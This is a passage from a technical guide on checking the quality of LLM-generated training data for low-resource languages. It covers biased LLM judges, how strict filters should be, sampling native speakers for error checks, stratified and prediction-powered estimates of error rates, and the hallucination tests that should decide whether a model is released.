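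A judge with this bias would discard native phrasing and keep translated-sounding phrasing, the fault a builder most wants to remove. Zhang and colleagues reduced the bias by training a judge to separate these features from the ones that matter. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges may do better without special training.

Gritta and colleagues' experiments show how shared preferences can make a filter look better than it is. They generated translations from English into African languages, used each estimator to select the best 2 million per language, and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table shows the improvement over training on a random selection, as measured by two of the estimators and by chrF++, a version of chrF not used for filtering.

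| Filter | Measured by MetricX | Measured by SSA-COMET | Measured by chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | +13.3% | +2.3% | −0.2% |
| SSA-COMET | +5.8% | +4.9% | +1.2% |
| AfriCOMET | +4.5% | +3.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all three | +9.6% | +4.3% | +0.7% |

Filtering with MetricX or SSA-COMET looks best when the same metric is used to evaluate the results. Filtering with MetricX improved the MetricX score by 13.3% but showed no gain in chrF++. Because chrF++ is crude and can miss real improvements in meaning, the true gain is probably between the two, but likely much smaller than 13%. The paper's advice to score each pair in the direction the model will translate calls for the same caution, because scoring in the opposite direction lowered the MetricX score by 12.0% but left chrF++ almost unchanged.

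Gritta and colleagues' best dataset contained only translations with an average z of at least 0.68, so billions of tokens from NLLB, an open translator released in 2022, scored about as well as the best quarter of human translations. It is more likely that the estimators give higher scores to machine-like text than that NLLB translates into Lingala better than most professionals. Gritta and colleagues note that their data scores as well as human translation, yet the models trained on it still don't reach the quality of translation between European and Asian languages. They call for research into why.

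### Judging in English, or with another model

A judge that is weak in Wolof can grade an English translation of each item instead. Sabolčec and colleagues trained their classifier on grades made this way, and its success suggests that the method works for judging what a page is about and how informative it is.

Translating the text into English works less well for judging the language itself, because a good translator turns clumsy Wolof into smooth English. Sabolčec and colleagues told their translator to preserve even the errors, but it is doubtful that a model can do so reliably in languages it handles poorly. A translator from the same model family as the generator may also undo the generator's mistakes. If both associate the same wrong Wolof word with "measles", the translation will correctly read "measles" and the judge will miss the error. *AFRICAPTION* (2025) also warns that translating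 back can make good text score too low, especially in languages with complex word forms or very little text.

*M-GATE* (2026) tested models by having them translate English text into another language and back, with several model judges comparing the two English versions. The judges agreed well in every language, with an average score of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was higher for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan (0.90), than for German (0.67). This doesn't show that the judges were better at Dzongkha, because this type of score rises when the items vary widely in quality, and the judges gave exactly the same grade less often for Dzongkha (68% of the time) than for German (77%). The judges also compared only the English versions, so a Dzongkha speaker might still reject the Dzongkha translation.

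Using a judge from a different developer is the other common precaution, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or architecture. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers made almost as many shared errors as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors between language models and a different kind of judging model from other vendors. Using more accurate models doesn't solve the problem either, since the 2025 paper found that they gave the same wrong answer more often.

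Four models can agree on a wrong answer surprisingly often. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about features of the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%). If the models had made mistakes independently, each would have had to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many, about as often as if it were guessing at random. This result is especially relevant because rare scripts are closer to low-resource languages than the material in most tests of shared errors.

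A judge from another family is still worth using, because it avoids models' known tendency to favour their own output and costs little more. Measuring how much it adds requires items that speakers have labelled, to count how many of the first judge's misses the second one catches. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges known to share errors, which needs the same kind of labels.

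### When a stricter filter makes a worse model

Each filter tends to discard certain kinds of good text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a tool to remove stray English lines from their data, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic because it mistook too much text in these languages for English. They also cite evidence that GlotLID favours religious text when it sorts web pages, so a strict cut-off could increase the share of scripture in a small corpus. Perplexity filters give worse scores to Tamil sentences that mention English names, which are common in news and business. A classifier that scores text for educational value will rank a textbook above a chat between friends, even if the chat is well written.

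Almost every filtering step risks discarding good dialect text, because most graded and reference text is in the standard written form. A perplexity filter treats dialect spellings as errors, a language identifier classifies them as another language, and a quality estimator scores them as poor translations. If three filters each discarded 20% of good dialect text independently, together they would remove about half of it.

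Sabolčec and colleagues looked for a loss of regional and cultural knowledge and mostly didn't find one. On a test of regional knowledge, their 8-billion-parameter models scored 38.2% and 38.6% with filtered pages and 38.0% with unfiltered ones. On a test of cultural knowledge, the model scored 61.6% with the multilingual classifier and 59.3% with one trained only on English pages. The second difference is small, but it suggests that the classifier should be trained on text from many languages. Neither test measures dialect or informal writing.

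Discarding good text matters most when the filter is weak. Suppose the weaker judge in the worked example became stricter, catching 80% of the bad items but discarding half the good ones. It would leave 4,000 bad items and 40,000 good ones. The share of bad items would fall only from 10.5% to 9.1%, and the builder would lose 28,000 more good items.

A looser filter can produce a better model. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping the top 15% of French web pages instead of the top 10% raised a model's average score from 40.6% to 42.1%. Gritta and colleagues' competitive sets of generated translations used cut-offs from 0.68 to 1.2, and the best set used the loosest. With raw translation pairs from the web, however, they could discard 96% of the tokens and train a model that scored about the same (0.530 against 0.528). Much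 of the raw text was evidently useless, although the result may be partly circular because SSA-COMET was part of the filter and was also used to score the models.

How strict the filter should be also depends on the amount of data. *Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR* (2026) reports experiments with generated speech that mixes German and English. Strict filtering helped most with small training sets, and faulty samples did less harm as the amount of data grew. Developers working in small languages therefore need the strictest filters, even though these also discard good text, which is already scarce. Strict filtering does less harm in some tasks. In the experiments on marking names, the benefit of generated examples levelled off after about 1,000 in some languages, so discarding some good examples loses very little.

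Developers can choose the cut-off by trying two or three values, training a small model on the data each one keeps, and testing the models on human-written text. Reading some of the rejected items is just as useful, because the remaining data will not show whether the filter has deleted every joke, dialect word or village name.

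## Validating the data with speakers of the language

Automatic filters miss an unknown number of faults in generated data, and speakers of the language are needed to count them. Their time is usually scarce, so dataset builders have to choose carefully which items to have checked. A random sample can be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. Speakers find more faults per hour in a targeted sample, taken from the items most likely to be wrong, but the error rate from that sample alone is misleading.

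### How many items to check

For a random sample of n items with an error rate of p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If about 10% of the items are faulty, speakers need to check 384 of them to estimate the rate to within 3 percentage points. A margin of 2 points takes 864 items, and a margin of 1 point takes nearly 3,500. These numbers are about the same for a dataset of 50,000 items as for one of 5 million. At three minutes per item, checking 384 items takes one speaker about 19 hours.

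A dataset can contain errors even if a sample of it has none. If 1% of the items are faulty, or 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000, a random sample of 300 still has a 5% chance of containing no faults. In general, if a random sample of n items has no errors, the highest plausible error rate for the dataset is about 3 ÷ n.

Many published checks use small samples. Datta and colleagues checked 50 translated question-answer pairs for each combination of language and subject, and judged between 40 and 48 correct. A result of 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from 79% to 96%. The checkers were also members of the research team, so they had more reason to be lenient than outside speakers would.

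These margins apply only if software picks the items at random from the finished dataset. Checking the first few hundred lines is not a substitute, because neighbouring items often come from the same source document and share its faults.

### Targeted checks and how to weight them

Names, numbers and dates are good places to look for faults. Datta and colleagues found that some translation systems turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future", and that one didn't recognise "Rd" as short for "Road". Questions about local matters are also risky, because the generating model was probably trained on little text about them. Medical and legal content needs extra checking because mistakes can do more harm. Items on which automatic checks disagree are also worth checking, such as a translation that one quality estimator scores highly and another scores poorly.

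Suppose a builder has 20,000 generated items in Kashmiri and divides them into three groups, or strata. Each item goes into the first stratum that fits it, so none is counted twice. Kashmiri speakers then check 200 random items from each stratum.

| Stratum | Items | Checked | Faulty | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or legal content | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Names, numbers, dates, local matters or disagreement between checks | 4,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
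| Everything else | 15,000 | 200 | 8 | 4% |

The two risky strata together have 100 faulty items out of 400, or 25%. Including the third stratum gives 108 out of 600, or 18%. Both figures are far too high for the dataset as a whole, because three quarters of the items are in the stratum with few faults. The correct estimate weights each rate by the stratum's share of the dataset:

0.05 × 30% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8.5%

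The margin of error is about 2.3 points, compared with 2.2 for a simple random sample of 600. Targeting therefore reduces precision very little here, and speakers check 200 medical and legal items instead of about 30. The weighting works only if the items within each stratum are a random sample, so it can't correct for a speaker who picks the items that look most suspicious.

The example also shows why speakers shouldn't skip the safest-looking items. Only 4% of the items in the largest stratum are faulty, but they account for about 600 of the dataset's 1,700 faulty items.

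*InstructLR* had native speakers review only part of its dataset in Zarma, a West African language with over six million speakers. An automatic checker accepted 42,902 of the 50,000 drafts, and five native speakers reviewed the other 7,098. About 72% of the reviewed drafts needed correction, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of the error rate among the accepted ones. If 5% of the accepted drafts are faulty, the dataset contains more than 2,000 faulty drafts that no native speaker has reviewed. Having native speakers review a random sample of 300 accepted drafts would have given a rough error rate.

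Researchers from NVIDIA and the Indian group AI4Bharat used automatic checks and native speakers to validate tests they had translated into Indian languages (*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, 2026). The speakers reviewed every item the automatic checks had rejected and a random 20% of the accepted items. They found 26.9% of the accepted items in that sample invalid and 45% of the rejected items acceptable.

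Judging by the published pass rates, the automatic checks accepted about 95% of all items, including roughly nine in ten of the faulty ones. The researchers corrected the faults that speakers found, but speakers saw only 20% of the accepted items, so about a fifth of the released test items may still be faulty. The true share may be lower, because a caption in the paper suggests that the random sample came only from items that had already needed correction.

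### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

PPI++, the estimator described earlier for hallucination rates, can also combine speakers' labels on a few hundred generated items with an LLM judge's labels on all of them. It is a form of prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Their 2024 version, PPI++, added a number λ that sets how much weight the judge's labels get:

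error rate = H + λ × (J_rest − J_sample)

H is the share of the random sample that speakers found faulty. J_sample is the share of that sample that the judge flagged, and J_rest is the share of the other items that it flagged. The earlier example with Kashmiri answers used a λ of about 1.

Suppose speakers find faults in 10% of 384 items, while the judge flags 15% of those items and 13.5% of the rest. If λ is 0.66, the estimate is 10% + 0.66 × (13.5% − 15%) = 9.0%. The estimate is lower than the speakers' figure because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the rest of the dataset.

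The judge's mistakes don't bias this estimate. Because the sample is random, the judge will on average flag the same share of items inside and outside it, so the term in brackets averages zero. If the judge flags nothing, the term is exactly zero and the estimate equals the speakers' figure.

A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise if λ is too high. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the margin of error, and the table applies them to the two judges from the filtering example. The strong judge catches 90% of faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, while the weak judge catches 60% and wrongly flags 15%. The table assumes a true error rate of 10%, 384 checked items and a very large dataset.

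| Method | Margin with the strong judge | Margin with the weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' labels only (λ = 0) | ±3.0 points | ±3.0 points |
| Full weight on the judge (λ = 1) | ±2.3 | ±4.1 |
| Best λ (0.66 and 0.26) | ±2.0 | ±2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.7 | ±8.3 |

For a large dataset, the best λ is the covariance between the speakers' and the judge's labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. The builder can estimate both from the checked items. With the best λ, 384 human labels are as informative as about 870 when combined with the strong judge's labels, but only about 430 with the weak judge's. Prediction-powered inference therefore saves the least speaker time in languages where judges are weakest, which often also have the fewest available speakers.

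The Rogan–Gladen correction suffers most from a weak judge. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples.

The method has two requirements. First, the choice of items to check must not depend on the labels already collected. Most versions assume this, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. Builders who use strata can apply the formula within each stratum and then weight the results. Second, the speakers' labels must be right, because the formula treats them as the truth.

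### What to ask the speakers

Asking speakers separately about fluency, meaning, truth and cultural fit is better than asking a single question such as "Is this item good?" Faults in these areas need different remedies, and a single answer doesn't show which kind of fault an item has.

| Question | What the speaker needs | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Is it fluent? | Only the text | A Zarma word has the wrong suffix |
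| Does it keep the meaning? | The text and its source | A Jinghpaw translation has police asking people to organise houses, not to move onto the pavement |
| Is it true? | The text and reliable documents | A school's founding date is wrong |
| Does it suit the readers? | The text and knowledge of local life | A Jinghpaw question assumes a spring season, which Kachin State in Myanmar doesn't have |

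Speakers should probably judge fluency before they see the English source, since knowing the intended meaning makes a clumsy sentence easier to accept. They also need an "I can't tell" option, especially when judging whether a sentence is true, because a fluent speaker of Zarma may not know enough about photosynthesis to check a claim about it. *InstructLR* warns that the generating model's factual errors could have passed into its data, since its reviewers checked grammar, spelling and fluency but not facts.

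An item can be usable and still need editing. In the review of Indian-language tests, speakers judged 95.9% of Nepali items valid but edited 60.3% of them. Counting every edit as a fault would therefore make most of the Nepali data seem bad.

The instructions speakers get about what counts as a fault can change the result as much as sampling error does. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports that native speakers rated 87% to 91% of generated claims good in English, Chinese and Spanish, but only 66% of 49 claims in Hindi. In 13% of the Hindi claims, the only problem was the phrase "among OECD countries", which the researchers later decided was acceptable. Accepting those claims raises the Hindi rate to about 79%. Only one speaker rated the claims in each language, so the Hindi claims may have been worse or the Hindi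 speaker may have been stricter, and the ratings can't show which.

At least two speakers should therefore label some of the same items independently. The simple share of matching labels is misleading when faults are rare. If two speakers each mark 10% of items as faulty at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

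Two speakers can agree on 94% of items and still have an alpha of 0.67 if chance alone would produce 18% disagreement. The Zarma reviewers had an alpha of 0.793 on 351 items, which is fairly good. Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two people can share a mistaken belief about a date.

Speakers can also disagree about the data because their dialects differ. Lombard, a Romance language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, has about 3.5 million speakers and no single accepted spelling. Someone from Brescia, in the east, could mark an ordinary western spelling as an error. Dataset builders can record each speaker's variety and offer the answer "correct, but not in my variety". They can then tell whether the dataset has many mistakes or just leaves out varieties that some of its intended users speak.

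### Recruiting, training and paying them

Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages, has a procedure that other projects can copy. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes how a project on marking names in text used it. Each language had three native speakers and a coordinator. Before training their own teams, the coordinators attended two online workshops and labelled 100 English sentences, which the organisers checked. At the end, each team discussed its disagreements and agreed on final labels. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset in ten African languages, used the same structure, with written contracts and a trial task that the coordinators reviewed before anyone joined fully.

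For *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), community members and other researchers reviewed model-generated text in this way. The dataset tests how models handle dangerous requests in ten African languages. The model Grok 3 wrote scenarios in English about particular countries, and three people from each country rated each scenario separately for plausibility and cultural authenticity. Three paid speakers then labelled the requests built from these scenarios as safe or unsafe. After machine translation, reviewers checked whether the translations were accurate and natural, and whether they had changed a request's intent.

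Azime and colleagues found that models often gave no useful help with unsafe requests because their answers were too poorly written, not because they refused. An automatic check that looked only for harmful help would have missed this, which is another reason to ask about fluency separately. The review can't remove every bias, because a model wrote the original scenarios and speakers could only accept, reject or correct them.

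Annotators usually need more than one round of training. For *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translation errors in Chinese languages, Mandarin annotators did two pilot rounds and Cantonese annotators did four. The organisers then kept reviewing the work in batches of 50 to 200 sentences, which let them clarify rules such as how to label missing punctuation.

Pay varies widely. The Zarma reviewers were volunteers, while *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) paid three speakers per language $80 each to rate recordings. It recruited the Hausa and Yoruba speakers through community contacts and the others on the freelance site Upwork. Paying by the hour is safer than paying by the item, which rewards people for approving everything quickly.

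Independent checkers may be hard to find in very small communities. *Oral to Web* (2026), which documents minority languages of Bangladesh, had a second speaker check what the first had provided, then presented the finished dataset to the community for acceptance. For one of the languages, only one speaker took part. Asking the community to accept the data can bring up objections that a list of questions would miss, but it is no substitute for measuring the error rate.

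### What audits by speakers have found

The best-known audit, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), covered web text rather than generated data. It examined 205 collections of text, each in a single language or language pair, from five large public datasets. Fifty-one volunteers labelled about 100 random lines from each collection as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all. They also noted which correct lines were very short or consisted of standard web-page text.

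Fifteen collections had no correct lines in the sample. By the rule for clean samples, up to about 3% of the lines in such a collection could still be usable. In CCAligned, a dataset of translated web pages, 54% of lines were correct when larger collections counted for more, but only 29% when every language counted equally. An overall quality figure can therefore hide very poor data in the languages with the least data.

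When no speaker was available, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. This works for spotting Irish text in a file labelled as another language, but not for judging whether a sentence is natural or true. Checking 100 lines took from under two minutes to two hours.

The problem persists in Lombard datasets, which Signoroni and Rychlý audited in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (June 2026). A native speaker labelled 100 random examples from each dataset. The Lombard–English part of NLLB, a large translation dataset, has 8.7 million sentence pairs, but only one of the 100 sampled was usable, which is compatible with about 2,000 to 475,000 usable pairs in total. Only 12% of the Lombard sample from HPLT 3.0 was usable, and much of the rest was in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese.

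Datasets that people had written or checked were much better, but they covered the language unevenly. At least 99% of the sample from one hand-translated training set was usable, but none of it used eastern spellings, a gap that an error rate alone wouldn't show.

Professional translations can also be inaccurate. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker per language to check 50 sentences from FLORES+, a widely used translation test whose creators claim a quality score above 90%. The speakers judged 34 sentences correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and only one in Jinghpaw. Thirteen of the Jinghpaw sentences had errors that made them unusable.

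These were the first 50 sentences of the set, not a random sample, so the exact rates may not hold for the rest. The South Azerbaijani result also depends on how strictly one judges spelling. Of the 50 sentences, 29 had spelling errors, and the speaker's main complaint was a missing invisible character that separates letters, though actual usage of it varies. The Jinghpaw result is too bad to be explained by strict judging or chance, and it shows that translations can't be assumed correct just because professionals produced them.

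Error rates in generated data also differ widely between languages that went through the same process. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, speakers judged 49.2% of the Urdu items and 46.6% of the Tamil items they reviewed to be valid, about half the Nepali figure. Urdu and Tamil both have far more text than Kashmiri, so the amount of text in a language doesn't reliably predict the quality of its generated data, and speakers need to review a sample from each language.

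### Training with and without the generated data

A low error rate doesn't guarantee that a dataset will improve a model. The data might be repetitive, or it might teach the model to answer questions it should decline. The most direct test is to train one model with the generated data and an otherwise identical model without it, then compare them on material that native speakers wrote.

*When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) found that the cleanest-looking data did not produce the best classifier. The study compared five ways of selecting 64 generated examples for each of eight tasks in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. An LLM judge accepted 90% of the labels in the examples chosen by one method, compared with 77% in examples taken without selection. But classifiers trained on the two sets had similar F1 scores, 0.163 and 0.167. A method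 that selected slightly less accurate examples did best, at 0.202.

All these scores are very low, each comes from one training run, and the differences are within the margin of error. No speaker checked the examples, so the study provides little evidence about how useful human validation is. It does support testing the trained model as well as the data.

The NVIDIA and AI4Bharat researchers ran larger tests in Punjabi and Malayalam. Each run used 100 billion tokens, including 45 billion from Indian-language data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Indian exam questions and on school arithmetic problems translated from English.

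| Indian-language training data | Punjabi exams | Punjabi arithmetic | Malayalam exams | Malayalam arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 59.1 | 66.7 | 59.7 | 69.2 |
| With a pool of 10 billion translated tokens | 63.1 | 78.2 | 62.3 | 76.5 |
| With the largest pool of translated tokens | 65.8 | 79.8 | 64.0 | 78.5 |

The translated data clearly helped, and most of the gain came from the first 10 billion tokens. The exam results are better evidence of this because training on translated text could give a model an advantage on translated arithmetic problems. But some exam questions were faulty. Three other models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher after the researchers repaired or removed faulty questions, and the researchers haven't yet rescored the trained models on the repaired test. They also didn't measure how often the models hallucinated in Punjabi or Malayalam.

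The choice of test can change which model scores better. Taguchi and colleagues found that Jinghpaw translation models trained on natural, high-quality text did worse than other models on FLORES+ but much better on a test the researchers built. The automatic scores in *InstructLR* have a related weakness, because the 1,000 test items came from the same generated dataset as the training items. A model could therefore score well by reproducing patterns in the generated text. In its more convincing human comparison, Zarma speakers preferred the answers of the model trained on the paper's data 78% of the time, compared with 12% for a model trained on plain machine translations.

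Researchers can set aside a fair test even when a language has very little text. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) used sentences from grammar books of languages such as Kalamang, an endangered language of Indonesia. The researchers kept 500 original sentences per language for testing and used the other 800 or so both for training and as a basis for generating more.

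Sentence translation doesn't show whether a model invents facts, so the test also needs questions that speakers write from local sources, such as newspapers and school textbooks. It is also useful to measure the share of true claims in longer answers, as Chataigner and colleagues did with biographies. *It's All Training* (2026) uses a similar measure and recommends giving credit for sensible caution, since the right century is better than a precise but wrong date. Speakers should mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

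Both models should answer the same questions, because this makes the comparison more precise. With 500 questions, if only one of the two models hallucinates on 15% of them, the margin of error on the difference in their hallucination rates is about 3.4 points. Training each version three times, if the budget allows, shows how much of the difference comes from chance in training.

### Results that should stop a release

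Before training, the builder should set the largest acceptable increase in the hallucination rate, for example 3 points. The release should go ahead only if the test rules out a larger increase. With a margin of error of 3.4 points, a measured fall of 1 point passes, because the true rate could have risen by at most 2.4 points. A measured rise of 1 point fails, because the true rise could be as large as 4.4 points. Testing with more questions would narrow the margin and might change that decision.

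Better accuracy isn't enough to justify a release. Suppose the two models give these results on questions written by Hausa speakers:

| | Without generated data | With generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 46% |
| Wrong | 25% | 34% |
| "I don't know" | 35% | 20% |

Training on the generated data raised accuracy by 6 points, but it also raised wrong answers by 9 points, mainly because the model abstained less often. Even among the questions it attempted, the share of wrong answers rose from 38% to 43%. The builder should stop the release because of this result, and could remove the riskiest stratum, add examples of honest abstention and train again.

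Medical content needs a separate error limit, because a few dangerous answers would barely affect the average. If speakers with medical training find a single wrong drug dose in a random sample of 300 medical items, the builder should hold back all medical items until someone qualified has checked each one, even if the trained model did well on every other test.
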